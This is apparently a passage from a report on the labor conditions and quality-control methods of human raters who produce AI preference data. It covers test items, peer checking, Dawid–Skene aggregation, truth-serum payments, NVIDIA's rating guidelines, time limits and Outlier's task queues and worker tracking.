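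*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that test items should have nearly certain answers and should look like the rest of the work. Otherwise, raters can recognize the test items and make an effort only on those. In the paper's experiments on Prolific, test items chosen this way revealed more about how people were working than the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box.

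Test questions with near-certain answers avoid most of the trouble with wrong answer keys, but they limit what the test can measure. A rater can answer these easy questions correctly and still be poor at close comparisons, where a company most needs careful judgement. If the company adds hard questions to measure that skill, people who are better at the task than the raters need to write the key. When the raters are doctors or lawyers and the key's writer is neither, the key is likely to be wrong where a rater's answer differs from it.

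### Checks by people and software

For long answers and rubrics, companies often have one worker check another's output. The checker scores the work against the instructions, then approves it, corrects it or sends it back. More senior staff may then sample the approved work and score the checkers.

A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a checker with no expertise in the subject had marked down their response. There was an appeal process, but managers preferred to avoid the work it involved. They advised raising the average by doing more good work, calling it "a numbers game".

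Suppose an expert is right about 90% of two-way choices, a checker is right about 80%, and they judge independently. They will disagree on 26 of every 100 items, and the expert will be right on 18 of those 26. If the checker's decision is final, nearly 70% of the expert's recorded mistakes will be correct answers. The share may be lower in practice, because a written explanation can persuade the checker and clear factual errors are easier to spot than to avoid. Checking works best for such errors and worst when the checker simply has a different opinion.

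Bai and colleagues tried having raters review each other's conversations. How often the reviewers agreed with the original choices was a poor guide to the quality of a conversation, which depended on its topic, the person's writing and the model's skill. The researchers then tested whether people who reviewed well also produced good conversations, but reviewing skill did not match the researchers' own spot-checks either.

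Software can easily check whether a rater finished suspiciously fast, always picked the answer on the left or left out a required field. A careless rater may trip several of these checks, but passing them shows only that the work has the right form. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with people working for Outlier and its competitors, an American teacher with a PhD describes failing a check after two hours of work on a document. The software flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but could not find the other before time ran out, and faced getting no pay for the task. The second problem may have been real, but the software did not tell the teacher what it was.

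### Agreement with other raters

When there is no answer key and no trusted checker, a company can give the same item to several people and score each of them by how often they agree with the others. The method assumes that careful people tend to give the same answer. It is cheap and, like test items, exposes people who answer at random.

Scoring raters by how often they agree also gives a rater who thinks her colleagues are mistaken a reason to hide it. Suppose she is 80% sure that answer A is better but expects 70% of her peers to choose B, perhaps because B is longer and sounds more confident. To reward accuracy, the company pays her a $1 bonus if her choice matches a randomly chosen rater's. Choosing A earns her 30 cents on average and choosing B earns her 70, so she makes more than twice as much by giving the answer she thinks is probably wrong. If the company could pay for correct answers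 instead, she would expect to earn 80 cents for A and 20 for B.

A method devised by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979 can partly protect her. It estimates the true answers and each rater's accuracy together:

1. Take the majority choice on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each rater is right, and which mistakes she tends to make, by comparing her choices with those answers.
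3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters who now appear more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates one rater's accuracy at 95% and two others' at 60%. The first chooses A and the others choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the weight for A is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and the weight for B is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of A is 0.152/(0.152 + 0.018), or about 89%. The method therefore favors the first rater's answer, and disagreeing with the other two doesn't lower her estimated accuracy much.

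But she gets that reliability estimate only by agreeing with other people on other items. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item has a true answer and that raters' mistakes are independent given that answer. It works well for careless raters but poorly when raters share a bias. If most raters prefer longer answers regardless of content, their mistakes are not independent, and the model treats their shared preference as the truth and lowers the estimated accuracy of anyone who doesn't share it. The model also needs several ratings of the same item, whereas Stiennon and colleagues usually collected just one to cover more comparisons.

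### Paying for honesty without an answer key

Economists and psychologists have designed payments that don't simply reward agreement. Most of these payments rely on the fact that people can learn something about others' opinions from their own. In the earlier example, a rater who favours A expects 30% of her peers to choose A. Suppose that raters who favour B expect only 15% of their peers to choose A.

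The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share choosing it / average predicted share)

The rater expects 30% of people to choose A. Most people favour B and underestimate support for A, so she expects the average prediction for A to be only about 18.5% (the method uses a geometric mean). Choosing A should therefore score ln(0.30/0.185), or about +0.48. For B, she expects an actual share of 70% and an average prediction of about 80%, which gives −0.14. Choosing A honestly should therefore earn her more, even though she expects to be in the minority. A second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions, so she has no reason to lie about those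 either.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2005, treats each rater's choice as a forecast of what another rater will choose, without asking for predictions. The company pays raters according to how accurate these forecasts are. Choosing A counts as forecasting a 30% chance that the other rater chooses A and a 70% chance of B, while choosing B counts as forecasting 15% and 85%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a rater who favours A expects a score of −0.61 if she chooses A and −0.68 if she chooses B. Scores closer to zero are better, so she again does best by being honest. The company can add a fixed sum to make the payments positive.

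These results depend on strong assumptions. Under peer prediction, the company must know what people with each opinion expect of their peers. If it wrongly assumed that those who favour A expect 60% of others to agree, it would score an honest A as a 60% forecast. The rater's expected score would fall to −0.79, and she would do better by choosing B. An expert who knows that most of her colleagues will miss something is in roughly this position. With the truth serum, the company avoids the problem by asking her for a prediction, but the method relies on people starting with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and updating them rationally. In its original form, it also needs many answers to each question.

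Raters can also coordinate, and under simple peer prediction a group that always picks the first answer may do better than an honest one. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh addressed this by subtracting two raters' agreement on unrelated items, so that choosing the same position every time earns nothing. However, none of these payment rules separates shared habits from shared knowledge. Raters who all chose the longer answer would still be paid under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, because they would agree more often on the same item than across different ones.

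In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that existing ways of comparing raters don't suit preference data, because people's tastes can differ without anyone being wrong. If 60% of careful raters prefer response A to response B, two of them picked at random agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips. Comparing a rater with an expert on such items therefore shows almost nothing about how carefully the rater works.

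One proposal is to repeat comparisons and check whether each rater makes the same choice again. A rater with stable preferences should, while one who is guessing will often change. This doesn't penalize raters who sincerely disagree with experts. However, it can't detect a consistent bias, so a rater who always chose the longer response would get a perfect score.

The researchers also worked out how pay should depend on such checks. A company can offer a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, or pay in proportion to the measured quality. Either way, it loses something because it can't observe effort directly. With proportional pay, doubling the number of items checked halves this loss. With a fixed bonus, the loss shrinks only slightly faster than the square root of that number, so halving it takes between three and four times as many checks. A fixed bonus is simpler to explain, but it gives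 raters far from the threshold less reason to try harder than those near it.

In the model, a bad rating is a random answer from someone saving effort. This reasonably describes fatigue or laziness, but it leaves out raters who work hard to guess what the checker wants, and a scoring system can reward that guessing.

### How quality scores differ from reputation scores

A freelancer's reputation score comes from clients' feedback, while a rater's quality score can come from a researcher's answer key, another rater or software. Sympathy pushes up the ratings clients give, but it can't raise a score based on a hidden answer key.

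The two measures also capture different things. For *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024), researchers had three Upwork annotators, each with a Job Success Score of 100%, rate explanations. Their agreement score was 0.167, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. The researchers attributed the low score to personal preferences about explanations. Three people are too few for a general conclusion, but clients' satisfaction with earlier jobs does not guarantee that freelancers will judge AI output alike.

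Raters know less about their scores than Upwork freelancers do, since Upwork shows which contracts helped or hurt. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. People in this position guess, much as the freelancers in Rahman's study did. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux et al., 2025) reports that some data workers thought hiding their degrees might get them more tasks, and one wondered whether to stop mentioning an engineering qualification.

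Challenging a score is difficult in both settings, but a freelancer with a bad one can still show new clients a portfolio or explain what happened. A rater often can't, because her score stays with the intermediary and a non-disclosure agreement may stop her from describing the work in detail to another employer. One contractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that this "hurts resumes". If she moves to another intermediary, she has to take its tests from the beginning, and more than half of the workers surveyed said they weren't paid for time spent on such tests.

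Raters also have fewer ways to protect their scores. Freelancers can turn away difficult clients, offer discounts or split a contract in two without changing how they translate or write code. A rater on a managed project doesn't choose the client or set the price. She can skip some tasks and work faster or slower, but otherwise she can mainly change her answers. This makes it more plausible that scoring affects raters' judgements than that it affects freelancers' work. However, the payment examples show only what raters would gain by changing an answer, not how many do.

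## Standardised tasks, instructions and time limits

Before a rater starts work, the company has usually standardised the task by deciding what she will look at, which answers she can choose from and roughly how long she should take. A quality score, by contrast, measures answers she has already given.

Standardisation is easily confused with skill requirements and quality control. Suppose a law firm wants a German lease translated. The firm sets a skill requirement if it considers only translators with a law degree, controls quality if it asks a second translator to read the result, and standardises the work if it gives the translator a glossary in which *Mieter* must always become "tenant". A firm can do any of these without the others, though standardised answers are much easier to check, which is one reason companies like them.

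### From negotiated contracts to microtasks

| Kind of work | Who defines the task | What the worker can answer | Who sets the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated Upwork contract | Client and freelancer together | Anything the client will accept | Client and freelancer together |
| Packaged Upwork service, such as a logo at a listed price | Freelancer, before any client appears | Her own design, within the package | Freelancer, as a listed delivery time |
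| Preference comparison | AI developer | One of a few options, sometimes with a short explanation | Developer or intermediary |
| Microtask | Client | Usually one label from a short list | Client or platform |

A packaged service is fairly standardised, but the freelancer sets its terms. For example, a designer decides that her logo package includes three drafts and takes five days, and she can change those terms next month.

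Typical Upwork work is less standardised than rating in all three respects. A designer can talk a client out of a bad idea, deliver something the client had not imagined, and ask for another week. A rater who thinks both answers miss the point may have only one button for saying so. Some Upwork jobs are exceptions, because AI developers have hired raters there too. Raymond and colleagues, who define data work as tasks "standardized into units of service", found that Upwork was popular with the Egyptian data workers they surveyed.

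For this mechanism, then, people who label images and social media posts are a better precedent for raters than Upwork's designers and programmers. Labelling work can be so standardised that it hardly matters who does it. Posada (2026), in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, describes a Venezuelan family whose 13-year-old son opened an account on the labelling platform Hive and began marking cars, signs and buildings in photographs. He eventually earned 18 cents. His parents and sister joined in, and the family divided the work by type of image.

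### How rater guidelines settle a judgement

Companies seldom publish the instructions they give to raters, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, prints them in full. The team collected more than 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers from over 6,400 people. Scale AI managed the raters for general, scientific and programming questions, and a firm called Translated managed those working in languages other than English.

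A rater first decides whether to judge the answers. She has to flag and skip any request for medical, legal or financial advice, whatever the user's intention. She would therefore have skipped the earlier question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, and the data would not have included her view that one answer was dangerous.

If the task is valid, she marks each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. She then says which answer is better and by how much, always giving priority to helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity normally count only when the answers tie on everything else. She can call one answer "much better" only if she scored it at least two points higher on helpfulness. If she considers the answers equal, she should slightly prefer the shorter one.

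Some rules decide particular cases. In one example, raters compare two answers about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The first correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the second gets the date and city right but names England. Raters should prefer the first, because the user mainly wanted to know who won. Few people would object to that, but another rule is more debatable. If a user writes in Chinese, the rater deducts two points for clarity when the chatbot replies in English and four when it replies in Japanese, on the assumption that the user is fluent in English. A rater with relatives who read only Chinese might doubt this assumption, but the example leaves her little room to act on her doubt.

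The rules also cover her explanations. Her comment on each answer must open with a set phrase rating its helpfulness, and she should avoid lists and expressions such as "I think that".

Despite the guidelines, the two companies' raters tended to give different verdicts. Scale AI's clustered around "better" for one side or the other, while Translated's clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, though the multilingual questions may also have been easier.

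The rule on length had limited effect as well. A reward model trained on the English-language comparisons favoured the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long and the correct one concise. The instructions gave raters no reason to reward length for its own sake. Longer answers in the training data may have been more complete, and the model may have learned from them to favour length itself.

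Instructions can also set how raters work while leaving the verdict to them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people compared AI-written research reports. Before choosing, they had to note what the question required, read both reports in full without comparing them, and then reread them side by side on four dimensions. The researchers wanted to stop them from deciding after a few paragraphs. Rules like these probably improve judgement, and they differ from rules about how many points to deduct.

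A rubric goes further by fixing both the criteria and how many points each is worth. The earlier rubric for summarising a lease gave five points for the correct notice period and three for the renewal deadline. Summary A gets both right and scores 8. Summary B gets the notice period right, omits the deadline, and warns the tenant that the landlord can raise the rent every six months. It scores 5 because the rubric gives no points for the warning.

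A housing lawyer might well prefer B, but anyone grading with this rubric has to prefer A. If the rubric's writer had given four points for mentioning rent increases, B would win by 9 to 8, even if the grader were no more or less careful.

### Whose view the instructions carry

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. The fieldwork, from 2019 to 2021, covered an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires and three platforms used by Venezuelans, all four of which are given pseudonyms. "Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a network of ideas, practices and objects through which power operates. Here it includes the instructions, the labelling software and the workers' economic circumstances. Most of the work was labelling images and text, and all of it predates ChatGPT.

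The categories in the documents often came from the client's country and business. In one task, workers sorted faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, and ambiguous. Many of the Latin American workers said this American scheme made no sense to them. A worker called Gonzalo described a task on hateful posts in which the client would not count a call to kick Latinos out as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. The client would mark his work as wrong if he disagreed, which gave him a clear reason to choose the client's label, though he didn't say which one he chose.

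Clients also missed things. One set of instructions for labelling street scenes covered pedestrians sitting on the ground, and the client only later added people lying on the ground or on benches. Anyone labelling the images could have noticed the gap, but on all three platforms workers could neither change the labels nor suggest new ones. (One platform did provide space for comments on some tasks.)

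Questioning the instructions could seem risky to workers. Several documents contained threats of bans and loss of pay for poor answers, including one that began "We value your individual opinion". Juan, whom one platform had expelled, said he could have asked why in its chat channel, but "if you ask anything, you get banned." This is one worker's belief, and the platform never explained his expulsion, so his account is better evidence of why workers keep quiet than of how often platforms punish questions.

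Workers at the Buenos Aires firm had salaries and managers they could ask for help. The firm's managers and team leaders wrote some instructions with its largest client, and on one project workers devised the labels themselves. Still, workers' objections rarely got past the managers to a client. Most workers said they followed the client's view when they were unsure about a label, because the client knew what the system was for.

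Miceli and Posada attribute workers' obedience largely to poverty and dependence on the work. The interviews make this plausible, especially for Venezuelans with no other source of dollars. But it is also sensible to defer to a client who knows the purpose of the data, and well-paid employees do the same. The researchers recruited platform workers through Facebook and Discord groups and through referrals from other workers. They did not compare labels from people who needed the money with labels from people who did not.

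In one sense, instructions easily support the third premise, that management changes raters' judgements, because that is their purpose. If a company wants everyone to apply its own definition of hate speech, it gets the result it wants when Gonzalo applies it. The harm comes when fixed categories exclude information the company needed, such as the people lying in the street.

### What a time limit does to pay

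Suppose a task pays $10 if the rater finishes within 20 minutes and $5 if she takes longer. A rater who takes the full 20 minutes earns $30 an hour, while one who needs 30 minutes to judge well earns $10 an hour. The fixed price causes half of this $20 drop and the late penalty causes the other half, since a flat $10 with no time limit would pay the slower rater $20 an hour.

Most tasks might take 20 minutes, and one in five might need 30. If the rater always takes the time she needs, she earns $45 in 110 minutes, or about $24.50 an hour. If she always stops at 20 minutes, she earns $30 an hour. If she spends two minutes recognising the hard task and then skips it, she earns $40 in 82 minutes, or about $29.30 an hour. Skipping costs her very little, so a careful rater has good reason to do it. The hard task then passes from one person to the next until it reaches somebody who is faster or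 willing to guess.

In a survey of American data workers that AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran between April and July 2025, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of these workers said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so every week.

In interviews, workers described several pay rules. One Telus worker said that if reviewing a video took ten minutes and the estimate was five, the company paid for five, which halved the hourly rate. A former worker said that on some Outlier projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and paid nothing. On one of these projects, raters had two hours to provoke an AI model into misbehaving. If the model was robust and did not misbehave, they earned nothing for those two hours, however quickly and well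 they had worked.

Time limits can also tighten while the task stays the same. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's account of a woman who rated Google's Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic. About six months into the job, her limit for reading, fact-checking and rating responses of around 500 words each fell from 30 minutes to 15. At 250 words a minute, reading two such responses takes four minutes, so the cut would have left her 11 minutes for everything else instead of 26. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, raters checking answers from Gemini's predecessor, Bard, against complicated instructions sometimes had three minutes.

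Raters may not always be able to skip a task. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

Many respondents also felt unprepared for their work. 46% said that, at least several times a week, they received tasks for which they had inadequate training. The headline figure of 87% who "regularly" received such tasks includes people who said it happened about once a month. Most respondents also found the standards for staying in good standing unclear. One rater in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers to be rated. A fact-checker in Florida described instructions that were revised three or four times in succession, wasting hundreds of hours of work. Raters in this position have strict limits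 on the form of their answers but little idea of what makes one good, which is worse than having detailed rules like NVIDIA's.

The organisers tested the questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union before circulating it online, and people with complaints, or with friends in the union, were probably more likely to respond. These percentages may therefore be too high for American data workers in general. The sample also included content moderators and technical writers, whose deadlines may differ from those of people who rate chatbots. Respondents judged for themselves whether the time was too short, and nobody timed them or checked whether longer limits would have made their work more accurate.

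### The case for standardisation

A manager at a Bulgarian labelling firm told Miceli and Posada that most problems came from people interpreting requirements differently, and seldom from laziness. Without a shared rule, a developer cannot tell whether two answers differ because of the content or because the raters understood the question differently. One worker in the study recalled a trainer telling her to "think like a machine". Her own opinion about what counts as a police car did not matter, because if she labelled one as an ordinary car, a self-driving car might learn to treat it as one.

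Standardisation can also be fairer to workers. A written scoring rule lets them predict their scores and gives them something to cite when they dispute one. The freelancers Rahman studied had no such rule and spent time guessing how they were scored. The Buenos Aires firm recorded every change to a client's instructions so that it could prove it had done what the client asked.

Vague instructions also cause errors. The InstructGPT researchers told raters to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that a rater reading this cannot tell whether to apply company policy, her own idea of harm or the community's. Raters will choose differently, so the reward model learns from a mixture of standards. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

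How much a developer should fix depends on why it is asking people at all. Coyne distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension:** raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to decide. Detailed rules and answer keys make sense, and the developer can overrule anyone who departs from them. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.
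- **Evidence:** raters tell the developer something it does not know, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. For facts, it should choose people with expertise and can expect them to agree. For community opinion, it needs a representative group and should expect disagreement.
- **Authority:** raters have a right to decide, as representatives of the public. Removing those who disagree with the developer would defeat the purpose.

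By this account, NVIDIA's rule on Chinese and Japanese replies is reasonable if NVIDIA wants its policy applied consistently, but a mistake if it wants to learn how much an English reply bothers Chinese users. Coyne recommends splitting a rating into parts and designing each for its purpose. A developer could, for instance, ask chemists whether an answer is correct, ask a cross-section of the public whether it is offensive, and write firm rules for its format.

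### When disagreement is not a mistake

Standardisation reduces disagreement between raters, but this is an improvement only if the disagreement was error. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarises research showing that disagreement often has other causes. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that people frequently disagree because an item is ambiguous. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. If careless slips had been the only cause, more ratings should have made one answer stand out.

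A single label can also make a doubtful case look certain. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected five new labels for each of 225 items from a dataset in which each item had one label recording whether a picture supported a sentence, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label changed to "neither" for about 23% of the items originally labelled as supported and 15% of those labelled as contradicted, while very few items switched to the opposite label. Three of the 21 labellers had co-written the paper, but they were never a majority on any item.

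Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected three to five ratings for each comparison, then kept the three that agreed most. They discarded the comparison if even those three were more than two points apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. Suppose three people say that the first answer is better and two say just as firmly that the second is. The filter removes the two dissenting ratings, and the comparison enters the training data as a clear win for the first answer. They report an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and acknowledge that the filtering contributed to it.

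Keeping every rating is not necessarily better. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement into poor task design or careless work, ambiguous items, and differences in perspective. The first is a fault that a developer should want to remove. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up from cues in the wording. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some apparent differences in values may therefore be noise.

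The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train on individual ratings without merging them first. Suppose six of ten raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model fits these ten ratings best when

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

If nine raters out of ten preferred A, the gap would be ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. If the developer takes a majority vote first, both cases become a single win for A. Training on that win alone would widen the gap as far as training allows, as a unanimous vote would. Training on the individual ratings lets the reward model learn that the first case is close.

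They do not show who disagreed or why. The four who preferred B might belong to one community, or they might have clicked at random. *NUTMEG* (2025) tries to tell these possibilities apart. Its method resembles Dawid–Skene but allows each group of raters its own true answer, and it estimates how likely each person is to answer carelessly. A rater who differs from the majority but usually agrees with her own group still counts as reliable. *Beyond Majority Voting* instead forms the groups from patterns of agreement in the ratings.

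A related method, jury learning, predicts how each rater would answer and lets the developer choose which groups of raters decide and in what proportions. This is more open than a hidden majority vote, but the developer still chooses the groups. Outsiders have trouble applying any of these methods because, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the preference datasets available for analysis typically contain only the question, the answers and the preferred choice.

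### Whether writing rubrics restores discretion

An expert who writes a rubric, unlike a rater who compares two answers, can add a criterion that nobody else thought of and decide how much it counts. The housing lawyer who had to prefer summary A could have added rent increases to the rubric, which would have made B the winner. Other lawyers can also see her reasoning and object to a missing criterion, which they can't do when a rater records only a choice.

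Her discretion partly limits other people's, because whoever applies the rubric is supposed to follow it. If ten lawyers compared the two summaries and one forgot about the rent clause, the other nine could outvote her. If she forgets it while writing a rubric, nobody can outvote her. Individual oversights should partly cancel out across thousands of tasks by different writers, but those that come from shared guidelines or shared training will not.

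Developers can concentrate this influence further. The 16 people who compared research reports all followed the same reading order and used the same four dimensions. A system then learned from their preferences how to write rubrics for other questions, so their judgements can affect the grading of reports that none of them will read.

Expert rubrics therefore mostly move discretion to fewer people, who have more of it than a rater making comparisons but less than a freelancer who negotiates her own brief. On projects like Katya's, other workers check the expert's rubric before the client receives it. An expert who expects a less knowledgeable checker to reject an unusual criterion has a reason to leave it out, even if she thinks it is the most important one.

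## Matching, monitoring and removal from work

Platforms decide who gets the chance to work, and they can take it away. A freelancer with an excellent score can't earn from it if clients never see her profile, nor can a rater who has passed every test earn anything while her queue is empty. Some platforms also record what people do on their computers while they work. These powers are a hard test of the second premise, that the same mechanisms govern freelancers and raters, because the two groups find work in quite different ways.

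### How freelancers reach clients

On Upwork, a freelancer can answer a job listing with a proposal, or a client can find her profile and invite her to apply. Software orders the listings she sees, the profiles in a client's search results, and the proposals the client receives. A high Job Success Score moves a profile up the search results, so a freelancer with a low score can expect fewer invitations and depends more on proposals.

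Freelancers pay to submit proposals, using purchased tokens called Connects, and can bid extra tokens to have a proposal appear near the top of the client's list. Everyone pays the same basic price to apply for a given job, but people who seldom win pay far more for each contract. If a proposal costs $2, a freelancer who wins one contract in 10 attempts spends $20 per contract, while someone who wins one in 50 spends $100.

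Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, interviewed 34 platform workers in Bangladesh, most of whom used Upwork or Fiverr, a marketplace for packaged services. Eight complained about having to pay for visibility. One said that even good performers stayed invisible unless they spent money, which favoured richer workers. However, a newcomer without a record can buy placement, which is an advantage over ranking by past success. Pallais's experiment on oDesk suggests that a first job could be worth the price.

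Platforms also recommend freelancers to clients. John Horton tested this in a field experiment on oDesk, published in 2017 as *The Effects of Algorithmic Labor Market Recommendations*. Randomly chosen employers who had posted a job received a list of suitable freelancers they could invite to apply, while the others had to search for themselves. For technical jobs, such as programming, employers who received recommendations were 20% more likely to hire someone. The recommendations helped most with jobs that were likely to attract few applicants, and Horton found no evidence that they reduced the hiring of other candidates.

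So recommendations can create additional work, and a freelancer whom the software passes over has not necessarily lost a job to someone else. But because the experiment compared employers, it doesn't show how work would be divided among freelancers if every employer received recommendations and the same people kept appearing on the lists.

### How one bad spell leads to another

Several of the Bangladeshi workers believed that platforms penalised absence. One told ATM Mizanur Rahman and Sultana that his ranking had dropped after a holiday with his family. Another received a warning for a short break he had announced in advance. Trainers taught newcomers to always send the last message in a chat, and one man felt he had to answer clients within an hour. A single late delivery or poor review could make a worker harder to find, and recovering often took weeks of extra work. Some workers did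 dozens of low-paid tasks to make themselves easier to find.

When a platform's ranking rewards recent work, a short absence can cost a freelancer a lot of income. Suppose the platform shows every profile to 10 clients a month, plus 15 more for each job the freelancer completed the month before, and one view in 20 leads to a job. A freelancer who completes two jobs a month gets 10 + 30 = 40 views, which lead to two more jobs, so her workload stays the same.

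Then she takes a month off and loses two jobs. In her first month back she gets 10 views, enough for half a job on average. The next month she gets 17.5, then about 23, and in the sixth month she is still at 33. By the time her views have fully recovered, she has lost eight jobs, two during the month off and six because of the ranking.

These numbers are invented, and interviews can't show how strong the effect is on any real platform. The man who went on holiday may have lost his ranking for another reason, such as new competitors. Platforms also have a sensible reason to favour recently active people, since clients don't want to write to freelancers who have left. A platform could avoid much of the harm by letting people mark themselves as away without a penalty.

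A freelancer who drops in the rankings can still send more proposals, lower her price or write to former clients. Raters have fewer options when they stop receiving work.

### How raters get tasks

An intermediary first decides whether to admit a rater, often through qualification tests and sometimes through an AI interview like the one Katya had with Melvin at Mercor. Admission doesn't guarantee work. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* describes hundreds, sometimes thousands, of LinkedIn advertisements in South Africa for "AI tutors" and "AI trainers" at Mindrift, a platform owned by the data company Toloka. After analysing thousands of the company's postings, the reporters concluded that it had limited work but recruited large numbers of people to look big enough to win lucrative contracts.

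Job postings are weak evidence of a motive. An intermediary might recruit more people than it needs because it can't predict which skills its next client will want. If demand for chemists doubles overnight, a firm with idle chemists who have already passed its tests can start at once. Whatever the motive, people waiting for work go unpaid if the firm pays only for completed tasks.

*Surveillance at Scale*, published by the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works on October 15, 2026, examines how this works on Outlier. The report draws on 35 interviews with workers in Europe and a technical analysis of the platform. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026), an article for the Italian outlet IrpiMedia, describes the report's findings and adds an interview with a former Outlier worker, identified by the pseudonym Clara.

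Outlier releases tasks in batches that several workers can see at the same time, and each task goes to the first worker who clicks on it. When a batch runs out, workers don't know when the next will arrive, and they aren't paid for the time they spend logged in and waiting. Workers typically had about 20 minutes to finish a task and received half the pay if they took longer. Clara, who spent two years on the platform, told Carrer that she finished each task as fast as she could and immediately started another, because other people would otherwise take her work.

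Careful raters lose more money when they share a queue of tasks than they would from a fixed price per task alone. Suppose a batch lasts an hour and each task pays $10. A rater who spends 15 minutes on each task completes four and earns $40, while one who spends 20 minutes completes three and earns $30. The slower rater could make up the $10 by working another 20 minutes if tasks were always available, but she can't once the batch is gone.

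The queue also affects whether raters skip hard tasks. A rater who expects another task to be waiting loses little by skipping one, but if she thinks there may be nothing else until tomorrow, she has a reason to keep a task she doesn't feel able to judge.

Waiting lowers the real wage too. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South who spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on platforms, 7.8 of them unpaid. At that ratio, a job advertised at $30 an hour pays about $20 for each hour spent on the platform. The study predates the boom in rating chatbots, so this is only a guide to how large the difference can be. Outlier workers remembered recruitment advertisements promising up to $30 or $40 an hour. According to Carrer, workers in the DiPLab sample earned an average of about €1,200 a month, 30% less than the cost of living, but this figure can't be used to check the advertised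 rates without knowing their hours.

DiPLab and its partners designed the research to support legal action. Le Bonniec and Casilli's *AI Workers' rights litigation* outlines the project, describing interviews across 12 EU countries, more than 50 internal training documents, and complaints by workers in California, followed by a technical analysis and then lawsuits or complaints. Researchers with this aim may have been especially likely to hear from people with grievances, and 35 people can't represent a platform that reportedly has more than 900,000. Still, the interviews are good evidence that the click-to-claim system exists, because every worker on the same project would encounter it on the website.

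### What the tracking tools recorded

Carrer reports that the researchers identified 16 software tools that Outlier used to monitor workers. Together, the tools collected biometric data, social media activity and behaviour on the platform, and sent data to outside companies, including social networks and the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and GroqCloud.

Many of these tools are common on ordinary websites. An advertising pixel, for example, is a small piece of code that makes a visitor's browser contact a company such as Facebook when a page opens. This can give the company the visitor's IP address, an identifier and the page's address. A shop might use a pixel to see whether its advertisements lead to sales, and an intermediary could use one to see which advertisements bring in workers. If the pixel also runs on the pages where people work, it can reveal much more than where they signed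 up.

Session replay is more detailed. A script records changes on a web page and the user's mouse movements, clicks and sometimes typing, along with the time of each event. Other software can play these events back in order, like a video, without anyone having filmed the screen. Web designers use these tools to see where visitors get stuck. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, DiPLab found that the file recorded on Outlier could reconstruct a work session from start to finish. This finding does not show how often anyone watched a replay or whether a manager used one to judge a rater.

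Carrer's figure of 16 is the total number of monitoring tools identified in the DiPLab report, including those that collect biometric data. Reuters gave a figure of up to 19, citing complaints that the privacy group noyb filed later that month, but this is the maximum number of trackers following people while they worked. The figures probably differ because one tool can place several trackers, and the number can change with the page or the date. Neither figure is an average per worker, so the gap doesn't show that monitoring increased.

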